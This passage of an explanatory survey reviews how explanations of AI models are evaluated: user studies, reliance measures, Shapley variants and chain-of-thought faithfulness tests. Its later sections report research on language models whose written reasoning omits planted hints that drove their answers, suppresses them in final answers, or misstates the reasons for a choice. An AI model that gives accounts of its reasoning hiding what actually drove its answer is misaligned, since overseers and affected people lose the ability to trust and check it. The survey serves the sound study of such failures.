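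Each reader answers two of the three questions correctly. An evaluator will conclude that leave-one-out is easier to understand if the questions are only about single records, and harder if they are about income as a whole. A sentence explaining that repayment history added 4 points and the higher of the two income records added 3 would let readers answer all three questions correctly.

Simulatability studies are easy to get wrong. Hase and Bansal found that earlier ones had tested people on the same inputs that the explanations described, even though some explanations include the model's output. A sound study goes roughly like this, with most of the steps taken from their design:

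1. Teach every participant the task with examples of inputs and outputs, and check that they have understood it.
2. Test them on inputs other than the ones explained. In a counterfactual test, explain the original input and ask about the changed one.
3. Include equal numbers of cases where the model is right and where it is wrong, so that people can't succeed by guessing the true answer. In a counterfactual test, the prediction should change half the time.
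4. Randomly assign participants to study the examples with explanations or to study the same examples for as long without them.
5. Require an answer to every question. Otherwise, a method whose explanations apply to only a few cases may look better than it is.
6. Report the difference in accuracy between the groups, with an interval that allows for repeated answers from the same person and to the same question.

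The fourth step differs from Hase and Bansal's method. They tested each person before and after showing them explanations, and attributed any improvement to the explanations. But by the second test, participants had already answered the same questions, and in the forward test they had also studied the examples twice. Some of the improvement could come from practice, which a separate control group would reveal.

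The participants were 32 undergraduates with some training in computing or statistics, who gave 2,166 responses about film reviews and census records. Before seeing explanations, they predicted the model's output correctly 63% of the time on film reviews and 71% on census records. LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points (±9) on census records but by only 1 point on film reviews. An explanation based on similar past cases raised counterfactual accuracy by 9.5 points. None of the other effects were clearly different from zero.

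Even the two successes are tentative, because the main results contain twenty comparisons and the usual 5% threshold would be expected to produce about one false positive. The failures are uncertain too, since the margins of error were mostly around 10 points. Later work applies counterfactual tests to language models' explanations of their own behavior. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) uses people as the readers, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and language models.

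### Making decisions with the model's advice

Many studies measure how accurately and quickly people make decisions with and without explanations, because few people need to predict a model's output for its own sake. A loan officer, for example, has to decide whether to approve a loan.

Accuracy alone doesn't show how people used the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, which means accepting an AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Reliance is different from trust, which is an attitude. Someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it.

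A simple score for appropriate reliance is the share of cases in which a person accepts correct advice or rejects incorrect advice. This score can rise even when people get no better at telling the two apart. Suppose the advice is right 80% of the time and people accept 70% of it without being able to tell good from bad. Their score is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. If an explanation persuades them to accept 75% but they still can't tell good from bad, the score rises to 0.65.

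*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports gains of about this size from explanations, 2.1 and 3.8 points in two comparisons. It warns against concluding that participants got better at telling correct advice from incorrect, because the effect on acceptance did not differ measurably between the two. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely on the AI more, and an exploratory analysis found that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Studies should therefore report separately how often people accept correct and incorrect advice.

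Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used novices as participants. Attempts to improve people's reliance on AI, including explanations, helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no explicit effect in six.

### Asking people for their opinion

It is much easier to ask people whether an explanation is good, and two well-known questionnaires do this. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale, by the psychologist Robert Hoffman and colleagues, asks whether an explanation is understandable, detailed enough, complete and useful. The System Causability Scale, by Andreas Holzinger and colleagues, asks people to rate their agreement with ten statements from 1 to 5 and divides the total by 50. The lowest possible score is therefore 0.2, which a reader might mistake for modest quality.

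*An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)* (2024) credits Hoffman and colleagues with applying the methods that psychologists use to develop tests. This is better than each research team inventing its own questions, because different studies can use the same items. But a reader's agreement that an explanation is complete shows only that it seemed complete, since the reader usually can't know what it left out.

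Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed why the system "thought what it did". These ratings did not predict whether participants then answered correctly. On text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points. An explanation that combined four methods was among the highest rated, but it improved accuracy on the census data by 0.3 points.

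### Eight kinds of Shapley value and 37 reviewers

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, combined all these measures in one experiment. The researchers work at the University of Porto and at Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software. They compared eight variants of the Shapley value that differ only in what replaces a missing feature:

- Zero and mean use a fixed value.
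- Uniform draws values evenly from a range.
- Marginal takes the missing values together from real records, while joint-marginal draws each one separately.
- Conditional favours records that resemble the case in question.
- Counterfactual uses altered cases that get a different prediction, and filtered conditional uses real records whose predictions fall in a chosen range.

Thirty-seven people completed 3,735 case reviews, about 100 each. The cases came from four public datasets (one on maternal health, two on credit and one on income) and a private set of real card payments. For each case, participants saw the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four largest attributions and short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". The variants appeared in random order, mixed with cases that had no explanation, and participants did not know which variant they saw. They marked the case as risky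 or not, gave their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. A statistical model then separated the effect of each variant from case difficulty and participant experience.

| Variant | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity | Sparsity rank | Deletion | Top feature matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 | 3.97 | 0.11 | 90% |
| Mean | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 | 4.39 | 0.19 | 83% |
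| Uniform | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 5.25 | 0.15 | 86% |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 4.40 | 0.16 | 80% |
| Joint-marginal | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 | 4.98 | 0.16 | 82% |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 | 5.68 | 0.16 | 63% |
| Counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 | 5.17 | 0.20 | 53% |
| Filtered conditional | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 0.18 | 90% |

The first three columns are odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, 1 means the same as with no explanation, and for clarity it means average. A lower sparsity rank means the variant's attributions were more concentrated, as measured by the L1/L2 ratio. Lower is also better for deletion, which here measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain as features are removed.

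No variant reliably improved accuracy, but the study could have missed a useful improvement. The standard error for joint-marginal implies a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 1.7 for the odds ratio. If participants were right 80% of the time without explanations, their accuracy with joint-marginal explanations could be anywhere from 76% to 87%. Explanations didn't save time either, and the zero variant lengthened the typical review by 16%.

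The effect on confidence was clearer. The conditional variant had an odds ratio of 1.58, so someone with an even chance of reporting strong confidence without an explanation would have a 61% chance with one. The counterfactual and mean variants had nearly as large an effect. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that explanations consistently increased confidence, which is a little too strong, since the results for the uniform and marginal variants are compatible with no effect.

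They describe the pattern as a risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine uncritically. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a reasonable cause for concern, but participants who started out underconfident would have become better calibrated. To tell which happened, we would need to know how confident participants were when they were wrong.

The metrics poorly predicted which explanations people found clear. The zero variant had the best deletion score but the worst clarity rating. The most concentrated variant, filtered conditional, had the second-worst clarity rating. When Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared individual cases, none of the standard metrics was associated with higher clarity or confidence, and more concentrated attributions were associated with lower confidence.

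The deletion result is unsurprising, because faithfulness and clarity are different properties. The experiment does not test sparsity fairly, because the sparsity ratio covers every feature (54 in the card-payment data), while participants saw only the top four. In a fair test, the same sparsity result would be more damaging than the deletion result, because sparsity is meant to predict how easy an explanation is to read.

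Exact Shapley values take too long to compute for live use, so the researchers trained neural networks to estimate them. The last column of the table shows how often the estimate picked the same top feature as a slower, more careful calculation. This was only 53% of the time for the counterfactual variant and 63% for the conditional variant. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues consider the estimates accurate enough to attribute the differences between variants to their definitions, which is hard to accept for these two. The low agreement also makes the confidence result more worrying, because these two variants raised people's confidence the most and were the most likely to name the wrong main factor.

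The study used tabular risk data and one screen layout in a controlled setting, so it can't show what happens as people get used to a tool over months. Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and 25 already knew about Shapley values. Refused applicants would probably find the charts harder to understand.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which revealed the AI's help in stages, participants also became more confident but not more accurate after seeing an explanation. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. They had been told that the AI was historically right about 76% of the time. If it was as accurate in the study, they would have done much better by copying its answers.

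### Cases where explanations helped

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from two preregistered image experiments with people doing their ordinary work, reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). Factory workers at Siemens made 9,600 judgements about whether circuit boards were defective, and radiologists made 5,650 about whether chest X-rays showed lung lesions. A random half of each group saw only the AI's score, and the other half also saw a heat map of the suspicious areas. The heat map improved performance by 7.7 percentage points among the factory workers (95% interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 points among the radiologists (1.1 to 8.3).

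The fraud study's margin of error is wide enough to include gains of that size, so the two results are compatible. The difference between the tasks probably matters too. A worker with about ten seconds per board can look at the highlighted spot and see whether a component is missing, while a fraud analyst who reads that the customer's age raised the score has nothing comparable to check. The heat map may therefore have helped by showing people where to look, without improving their understanding of how the model works.

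Work on self-driving cars tests understanding more directly. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in September 2026) presents CW-Net, which displays concepts such as "close to cyclist" while the car drives. The car's planner has to use those concepts to choose its path. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, a safety driver on a test track assumed that the car was stopping because it had taken a cyclist into account. The display showed that this was wrong. The planner was not set up to use information about cyclists, and an emergency braking system had been stopping the car at the last moment.

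The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* describes an online study of 99 people that compared these concepts with a display of speed and steering. That display is a better control than a blank screen because it gave both groups something extra to read. The concepts helped people predict what the car would do, including in surprising situations. However, the researchers had tested only one type of planner in a limited set of scenarios, and nobody has shown that displaying the concepts prevents crashes.

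### How often researchers test with people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Only 253 mentioned testing with people in their titles or abstracts. The researchers read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested with people.

That figure is almost certainly too low. The search looked for words such as "human" or "user" just before words such as "experiment", "test" or "evaluation", but not before "study", so it would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". The total also includes papers that apply existing methods without proposing new ones.

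Nauta and colleagues' figure covers papers that introduce a method, so it is a better guide to how developers behave. About one in five of those papers tested with users. A survey of 100 studies of counterfactual explanations, cited in *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), found a similar share, 21%. Only 7% compared different methods with users, which is the comparison someone needs when choosing between them. The quality of user studies also varies. Of Suh and colleagues' 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many only asked participants whether they found the output explainable.

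### Language models in place of participants

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models in place of human participants. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated one user study with seven models and reproduced most of its conclusions, though agreement varied with the model and its settings.

In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) report the largest test so far. They gave 14 models adapted versions of five published studies and used rank correlation to compare the models' rankings with people's.

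| Purpose of the explanation | What the models ranked | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading someone to watch a film | 6 conditions | 0.76 |
| Teaching a rule | 3 conditions | 0.71 |
| Helping people use AI advice | 3 conditions | 0.67 |
| Improving a model | 3 conditions | 0.57 |
| Suggesting how to get a loan | 200 plans | 0.51 |

The overall average correlation was 0.65, and the best model, GPT-5 mini, reached 0.88. These numbers are less impressive than they look because there were only three conditions, so a random ordering has a one in six chance of matching the human ordering exactly and a one in two chance of scoring at least 0.5. The models did beat chance, since 13 of the 14 had a positive correlation on teaching and all 14 did on AI advice. But two versions of Claude scored −0.5 on improving a model. The researchers also left a text task out of the main results because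 the models were so accurate without help that explanations could make little difference.

Their intervals don't include the uncertainty in the human ranking. In the teaching study, people scored 63.6% with counterfactual explanations, 61.4% with causal ones and 59.0% with neither. Repeating the study with new participants might well produce a different order.

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley give a condition under which a model must rank two explanations, A and B, as people would, even if its average scores are wrong:

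|error for A − error for B| < |human average for A − human average for B|

In the teaching study, for example, the model's scores could be 20 points too high and still rank counterfactual and causal explanations correctly, as long as the errors for the two differed by no more than 2.2 points. Language models are therefore most dependable when one explanation is much better than another, but a small study with people would also detect a difference that large.

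The model used to predict behaviour from explanations is a setting of the metric. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) had five language models predict another model's behaviour with and without its explanations. After that model was trained to explain itself, its explanations helped the weaker predictors and misled the stronger ones. An evaluator could therefore report success or failure for the same explanations, depending on the predictor chosen.

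Simulated participants may also be too uniform. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists attempts to validate such simulations. One attempt compared them with 3,200 people from 16 identity groups and, according to its title, language models can "misportray and flatten" those groups. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found signs of bias and a lack of depth in the model's judgements. Both findings matter for credit notices, whose readers differ widely in education and knowledge of lending.

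Language models are useful for testing a study's questions and dropping explanations that clearly don't work, roughly as Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley recommend. *ConSim* (2025), which uses language models to compare concept-based explanations, also treats the results as an approximation that can justify a later study with people. Language models are least suited to detecting overconfidence, because a model's stated confidence doesn't show whether the lender's loan officers will stop checking.

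## Does a language model's own account match what drove its answer?

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads each application, writes out its reasoning and then recommends approval or refusal. The tests for attributions no longer fit. A deletion test needs a ranking of the features, but written reasoning doesn't rank them and may mention only two of the four fields. It can also contain claims that an attribution can't express, such as "the two income records agree". A chain of thought can be a cause of the answer as well as a description of it, because the model produces its answer from both the application and the reasoning.

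A chain of thought can leave out something that influenced the answer, or it can have no influence on the answer. Researchers call both failures "unfaithful", which causes much confusion because most tests detect only one of them.

### Planting a hint

The best-known test adds an influence to the question and checks whether the reasoning admits it. Miles Turpin and colleagues used it in 2023, and Yanda Chen and colleagues applied it in 2025 to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, run it like this:

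1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Pick one of the other options at random and ask again with a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B."
3. Keep the question only if the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The score is the share of switches that the reasoning acknowledges. Turpin and colleagues found that models' explanations rarely mentioned the planted influence. In Zaman and Srivastava's main experiment, the three small models scored 20% or less on every dataset and with every type of hint.

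Some switches to the hinted option have nothing to do with the hint. Suppose a model switches to that option on 10% of questions, but on 3% of questions it would have switched anyway if asked again without the hint. Then the hint had no influence in 30% of the counted cases, and a model that always reported the hint's influence accurately would score about 70%. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance. It also uses only wrong hints, on questions that the model otherwise answers correctly.

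The LessWrong post *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on* reports that every Claude model was more faithful when it followed a wrong hint than when it followed a correct one, and that twenty other models showed the same pattern. A correct hint may lead the model to a valid argument, which it then gives without mentioning the hint. If so, tests with wrong hints overstate how often models admit to ordinary help.

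The newest models are harder to assess because they show only a summary of their reasoning. According to the same post, this is true of Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and all the GPT and Gemini models it covers. A hint missing from the summary may still appear in the full reasoning, so the score partly depends on what the summary includes.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests models without giving them a hint, by asking "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Models sometimes argued plausibly for "yes" both times, apparently because of a general leaning towards "yes" that their reasoning never mentioned. The rate of these contradictions was up to 13% for some production models but only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The test catches only contradictions, so a model that gives consistent answers for unstated reasons will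 pass, and DeepSeek-R1's low rate doesn't show that its reasoning is nearly always faithful.

### One set of transcripts, three scores

Someone or something has to decide whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint, and Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, shows how much depends on that decision. Young put 498 exam questions to 12 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with five types of hint. The hint could be an expert's opinion (sycophancy), an answer the model had supposedly given before (consistency), data attached to the question (metadata), the grading code (grader) or improperly obtained information (unethical). In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. Three classifiers then judged all of them:

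- A keyword detector with 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found 74.4% faithful.
- A pipeline that used the same patterns, and then a majority vote of three language models where no pattern matched, found 82.6% faithful.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, found 69.7% faithful.

The gap between the pipeline and Sonnet varied enormously with the type of hint.

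| Hint | Pipeline | Sonnet | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 97.3% | 53.9% | 56.5% | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 68.6% | 35.5% | 50.9% | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 70.7% | 0.36 |
| Unethical | 88.4% | 79.4% | 82.3% | 0.35 |
| Grader | 80.6% | 77.7% | 80.8% | 0.42 |

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

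For sycophancy, the two classifiers agreed on 56.5% of cases. If they had labeled cases "faithful" independently at random, at their actual rates of 97.3% and 53.9%, they would have agreed on 0.973 × 0.539 + 0.027 × 0.461 = 53.7%. Their agreement is therefore barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.028/0.463 = 0.06.

The pipeline and Sonnet disagree because mentioning a hint differs from relying on it. In a typical disputed case, the model writes that the professor suggested B, and that after careful analysis of the chemistry it also arrives at B. The keyword detector finds the mention of the professor and marks the case as faithful. Sonnet classifies the analysis as the stated reason and the professor as an aside, so it marks the case as unfaithful. Of the 2,034 sycophancy cases, the pipeline alone marked 883 as faithful, and Sonnet alone marked 2.

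Young considers both readings defensible. But all of these models had given a different answer without the hint, so "I also arrive at B" is probably misleading. Sonnet's reading is better for judging whether the text shows what drove the answer, though a mention is enough if the aim is only to alert the reader to the hint. Sonnet wasn't always the stricter judge. It counted a remark about the "expected format" as an implicit reference to a metadata hint, which seems lenient.

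The choice of classifier also changes which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the pipeline (98.9%) and seventh under Sonnet (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% under the pipeline and 74.8% under Sonnet. It scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' study, but that study also used different prompts and a different version of the model.

The keyword detector's headline figure of 74.4% needs caution because it matches Young's results by model but not the results by hint type, which average 81.9% over the same 10,276 cases. The figures for the pipeline and Sonnet are consistent, so the main finding stands. Young had no human labels, so the study can't show which classifier made fewer mistakes. Young recommends reporting a range, such as 69.7% to 82.6%, but that looks like a margin of error around one quantity. The two ends measure different things,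 so separate scores for mention and reliance would be clearer.

The measured acknowledgment rate also depends on which text the classifier reads. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a companion study, GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its thinking traces but in none of its final answers. For Step-3.5-Flash, the figures were 97.8% and 3.0%. The paper describes this as suppression, though a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

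### Editing the chain of thought

A hint test cannot show whether the model used its reasoning at all. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this by editing the reasoning and asking for the answer again. They made four kinds of edit:

- Early answering cuts the reasoning off after each sentence.
- Adding mistakes corrupts one sentence and lets the model continue from there.
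- Filler tokens replace the reasoning with dots.
- Paraphrasing rewords the beginning and lets the model continue.

In one question, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two percentages and correctly answered 7.2%. When the researchers' mistake generator changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options. It then chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%, so it had clearly used the altered text.

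For the first two edits, the score is roughly the share of altered chains that lead to a different answer. These are the results for four of the eight tasks, using a model with 175 billion parameters:

| Task | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
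| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

A changed answer is good evidence that the reasoning mattered, but an unchanged answer is ambiguous. On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time without any reasoning, so there was little for the reasoning to change. The reasoning may still have accurately described how the model reached its answer. Lanham and colleagues say that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can be faithful.

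This ambiguity affects comparisons between models. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of the 175-billion-parameter model. Lanham and colleagues describe the larger model as less faithful, but it may have needed the reasoning less. They also found that it relied on reasoning more when the sums were harder.

A capable model may also correct the planted mistake. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes silent correction, where the reasoning contains an error but the answer doesn't reflect it, so the written steps can't be the full account. A model that writes "that should be 24%" and carries on has described its correction accurately, but it gets the same score because the answer is the same. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes between cutting the text, which tests whether the model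 needs its reasoning, and planting an error, which tests whether the reasoning constrains what follows.

The other two edits tested for hidden uses of the text. Filler tokens didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning didn't come merely from extra computing time. Paraphrasing hardly changed accuracy, so the exact wording probably didn't encode useful hidden information. Both results are for a 2023 model and may not hold for current ones.

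### An omitted influence is not an unused chain of thought

Suppose someone adds a note to the loan application saying that the branch manager would refuse it, and the language model changes its answer to a refusal. The two kinds of test can then give any combination of results.

| | Editing the reasoning changes the answer | Editing the reasoning changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning admits the note's influence | Passes both | Passes only the hint test |
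| Reasoning talks only about income | Passes only the editing test | Fails both |

Zaman and Srivastava looked for the bottom-left case. They took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and replaced them with dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one small Llama model with one type of hint. They also used unlearning, in which they trained a model to forget the content of one reasoning step and checked whether its answer changed. For the same Llama model, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step that affected the answer.

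They then measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the reasoning. In the loan example, suppose the probability of refusal starts at 0.1. The evaluator adds the manager's note but keeps the original reasoning, and the probability rises to 0.4, a direct effect of 0.3. The evaluator then removes the note and instead inserts the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it. If the probability is 0.5, the indirect effect is 0.4, even if that reasoning never mentions the manager. With the professor's hint, all three small models had an indirect effect clearly different from zero on all three datasets.

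This is good evidence against the claim that such reasoning has no effect on the answer. Zaman and Srivastava go further and suggest that many of the omissions make an explanation incomplete rather than unfaithful. That distinction wouldn't help the applicant, who would read about income and never learn about the note. Even if the explanation is only incomplete, it fails any standard that requires it to mention whatever changed the decision.

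Their other argument for incompleteness is weaker. They sampled many chains of thought per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k would mention the hint. For Gemma-3-4B with the professor's hint, this chance reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16. They argue that a steady rise doesn't fit a model that is honest only at random, but the chance of at least one mention can never fall as k grows. If each chain independently mentioned the hint 13% of the time, the chance of at least one mention in sixteen chains would be 0.89, yet someone who read only one chain would see no mention 87% of the time.

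### Measuring the flow of information

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, measure these failures separately and without a planted hint. They require a chain of thought to have three properties:

- Sufficiency: another model that sees only the reasoning has little uncertainty about the answer.
- Completeness: once the reasoning is known, the prompt reveals almost nothing more about the answer.
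- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

An omitted hint violates completeness, and an unused chain of thought violates necessity. Jia and colleagues measure completeness and necessity by blocking the model's access to either the prompt or the reasoning while it answers, and recording how far its answer probabilities shift. They measure the shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the probabilities don't change. A second set of metrics uses gradients to compare how sensitive the answer is to the words in the prompt and to the words in the reasoning.

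Jia and colleagues tested the metrics on two models. As judged by four language models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged hints in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Qwen3-8B also scored better on the sufficiency and gradient metrics. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B scored better on the KL metric for necessity, even though it acknowledged hints less often, and Jia and colleagues conclude that this metric is unreliable.

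That conclusion may be too harsh. Acknowledging a hint is evidence of completeness, and they themselves say that the three properties are logically independent. So Qwen3-8B could admit hints more often and still depend less on its reasoning, in which case the inverted score would be correct. With only two models, a metric that ranked them at random would also have picked the expected order half the time.

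The definitions have a further problem because chains of thought usually end by stating the answer. A text that ends "so the answer is B" counts as sufficient, and almost complete, even if it omits the hint that led the model to B. An evaluator would have to remove statements of the answer before measuring.

### Comparing what the answer and the explanation depend on

CC-SHAP, a metric by Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank, uses attribution to compute how much each word of the input contributed to the model's answer and, separately, to its written explanation. The score is the cosine similarity between the two lists of contributions, where 1 means they are proportional. If the four fields of the loan application contributed (4, 1.5, 1.5, 0) to the answer and (1, 3, 3, 0) to the explanation, the score would be 0.66.

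CC-SHAP can detect when an explanation draws on different information from the answer, but it does not evaluate the explanation's meaning. For example, "refused because of low income" and "refused despite high income" could get the same score because both depend on the income records.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, make a similar comparison inside the model. They break its internal activity into features that ideally each stand for one concept, and find those that are active both when the model answers directly and when it answers after reasoning. They then remove these shared features and measure how far the probability of the answer drops. Removing equal numbers of features that weren't shared caused almost no drop. The amount of overlap by itself was a poor guide to the size of the drop, since cases with above-median overlap were only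 8% more likely than average to have an above-median drop.

The experiment shows that the shared features affect the answer, but not that the reasoning is faithful. Wang and colleagues test only cases in which both routes lead to the same answer, and they compare activity just before the model gives it. Some of the shared features may therefore represent only the answer, in which case removing them would make that answer less likely even if the reasoning were a rationalisation.

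### Whether a gain on one metric carries over

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) used training to test whether these metrics measure the same thing. They sampled several chains of thought per question, scored them with one metric and trained the model towards the highest-scoring ones. They then scored the trained model with the other metrics. They left out the hint test because of Young's findings about its classifiers.

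Training on one of Lanham and colleagues' four edits improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on the other. If gains and losses were equally likely, about 36 would be improvements. Training on the unlearning test improved scores on the edits more reliably, in 47 of 55 comparisons. Training on the edits raised the unlearning score only slightly. Filler tokens, the edit that carried over best, raised it by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Better faithfulness on one of these metrics is therefore little evidence of better faithfulness on the others.

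### Predicting new answers from the explanation

Another family of tests asks whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. This is the counterfactual simulatability test from the previous section, usually with a language model as the reader. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that it will outlast tests based on hints and errors, since capable models fall for fewer of them. They score explanations by normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

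NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the reader's accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove a third of the errors, so NSG is 0.33. A negative value means the explanations lower the reader's accuracy.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answers. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a second real record that differed from the first in at most two features. Across 7,000 pairs of records, every model's explanations improved the predictions, with an NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. They also improved them more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that other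 models lack.

The explanations still failed in important cases. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it chose to swerve. For the six proprietary models whose rates the paper lists, 5.8% to 8.8% of explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. Some of these failures may reflect random variation, because each model answered each question only once.

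Using real records keeps the questions realistic but limits what the test can detect. If the employer's and the bank's income records always match, an explanation that names the wrong one will predict the model's answers to real applications as well as one that names the right one. Only an artificial application in which the records differ could expose the mistake. The comparison case also mustn't differ too much from the original, or the reader has to guess what other information the model has. Mayne and colleagues cite a model's correct explanation that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea. To predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the reader has to know what weight it would give for a dollar bill.

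The positive result may not extend far beyond tables of features. *Would this change your answer?* examined unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. The explanations that two Qwen models gave before any extra training did not help any of five readers, the strongest of which was Claude Opus 4.8. A model can probably name the deciding feature among ten much more easily than it can identify what in a long prompt triggered a strange reply.

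*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) adapts the prediction test to agents. Its benchmark trains three agents with different goals to play Crafter, an open-world survival game, and a separate language model explains what each agent does. An evaluator model uses each explanation to make five predictions about how the agent will act after a specific change to the game. The software then makes each change and runs the agent to check the prediction, rather than relying on the evaluator's judgment. A language model without special checks scored 0.99 for fluency but 0.14 for faithfulness, and the best existing system scored 0.20 for faithfulness. The paper's method, FAX, tests the claims in a draft explanation against the agent before writing the final version, and it scored 0.46 for faithfulness.

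That doesn't mean 46% of its statements were true. The predictions come from the explanation, so an explanation that makes a few simple claims gets an easier test than one that describes a whole strategy. FAX also checks its drafts by editing the game state, the same kind of intervention the benchmark uses to score them.

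## How are explanations of a model's internal parts scored?

A language model's explanation of its answer can leave out what drove that answer, so some researchers look inside the model. They may claim that a circuit, a small subset of the network's components, produces a particular behaviour, or describe in words what activates a single component.

### Switching off everything outside the circuit

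Suppose the lender's score comes from a small network with four parts. The first outputs 4a for repayment history, the second 3b for the employer's income record, and the third 3c for the bank's record. The fourth reads the irrelevant field and always outputs 0. A final step adds the history output to the larger of the two income outputs, which gives 7 for the usual applicant.

To test a circuit C, an evaluator leaves its parts running, switches off all the others (researchers call this ablation) and records the output, m. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that explain networks from the inside, define

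faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

where N is the whole network and ∅ is the network with every part switched off. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the network's output, and 0 means that it recovers nothing.

A part that is turned off still has to output something, just as a removed input needs a replacement value. Suppose the history part and each income part output 2 on average across applicants, and someone claims that the history part is the whole circuit.

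| What the switched-off parts output | m(C) | m(∅) | m(C) / m(N) | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4 | 0 | 57% | 57% |
| Their averages | 6 | 4 | 86% | 67% |
| Values from an applicant with the same income but a = 0 | 7 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
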